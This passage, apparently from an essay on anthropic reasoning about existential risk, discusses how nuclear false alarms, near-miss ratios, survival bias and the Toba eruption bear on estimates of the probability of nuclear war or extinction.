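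If we start by thinking the theories equally likely, 77 years without a war lower the probability of the higher-risk theory only from 50% to 43%. But suppose historians then find ten serious false alarms in those years. The higher-risk theory predicts about 15, and the lower-risk theory between one and two. Together, the false alarms and the absence of war favour the higher-risk theory by nearly 10,000 to one.

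Counting alarms shows how often something starts to go wrong, but not how likely each alarm was to end in war. To estimate that, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* uses a ratio from other fields, where there are about 100 near misses for every accident. If that holds for nuclear war, 20 near misses would have meant an 18% chance of at least one war, and 100 would have meant a 63% chance. The essay assumes that there were many more near misses than we know of, and concludes that a war was very likely. But missile officers may not make and catch mistakes at the same rate as people in other fields.

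The outcomes of the near misses are also some evidence about this chance. If each of ten close calls had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or under 6%. Someone who gives such high figures to many incidents has probably overestimated the risk, unless we have been very lucky. Survival does affect this part of the formula with α and β, since each disaster that people live through makes it less likely that such disasters are usually fatal.

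Far fewer natural events are candidates for a near miss with extinction. One commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* thought there had been few such near misses, if any. Ćirković and colleagues suggest one candidate, the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. Later archaeological finds, however, indicate that some groups in southern Africa came through it well. If eruptions that kill everyone were common, slightly smaller ones that kill nearly everyone should be common too, and we would have found their traces.

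CRASSH's *Less Hollywood more car crash* describes a diagram of the ways a nuclear war could start, and reports that most of the stages on it have happened. It concludes that near misses are a systemic feature of having nuclear weapons rather than freak accidents. It is still hard to estimate the probability of nuclear war from past incidents, because governments keep many of them secret and people disagree about which ones came close to war. An alarm that an officer dismissed within minutes may show that the warning system is unreliable, that the checks on it work, or both.
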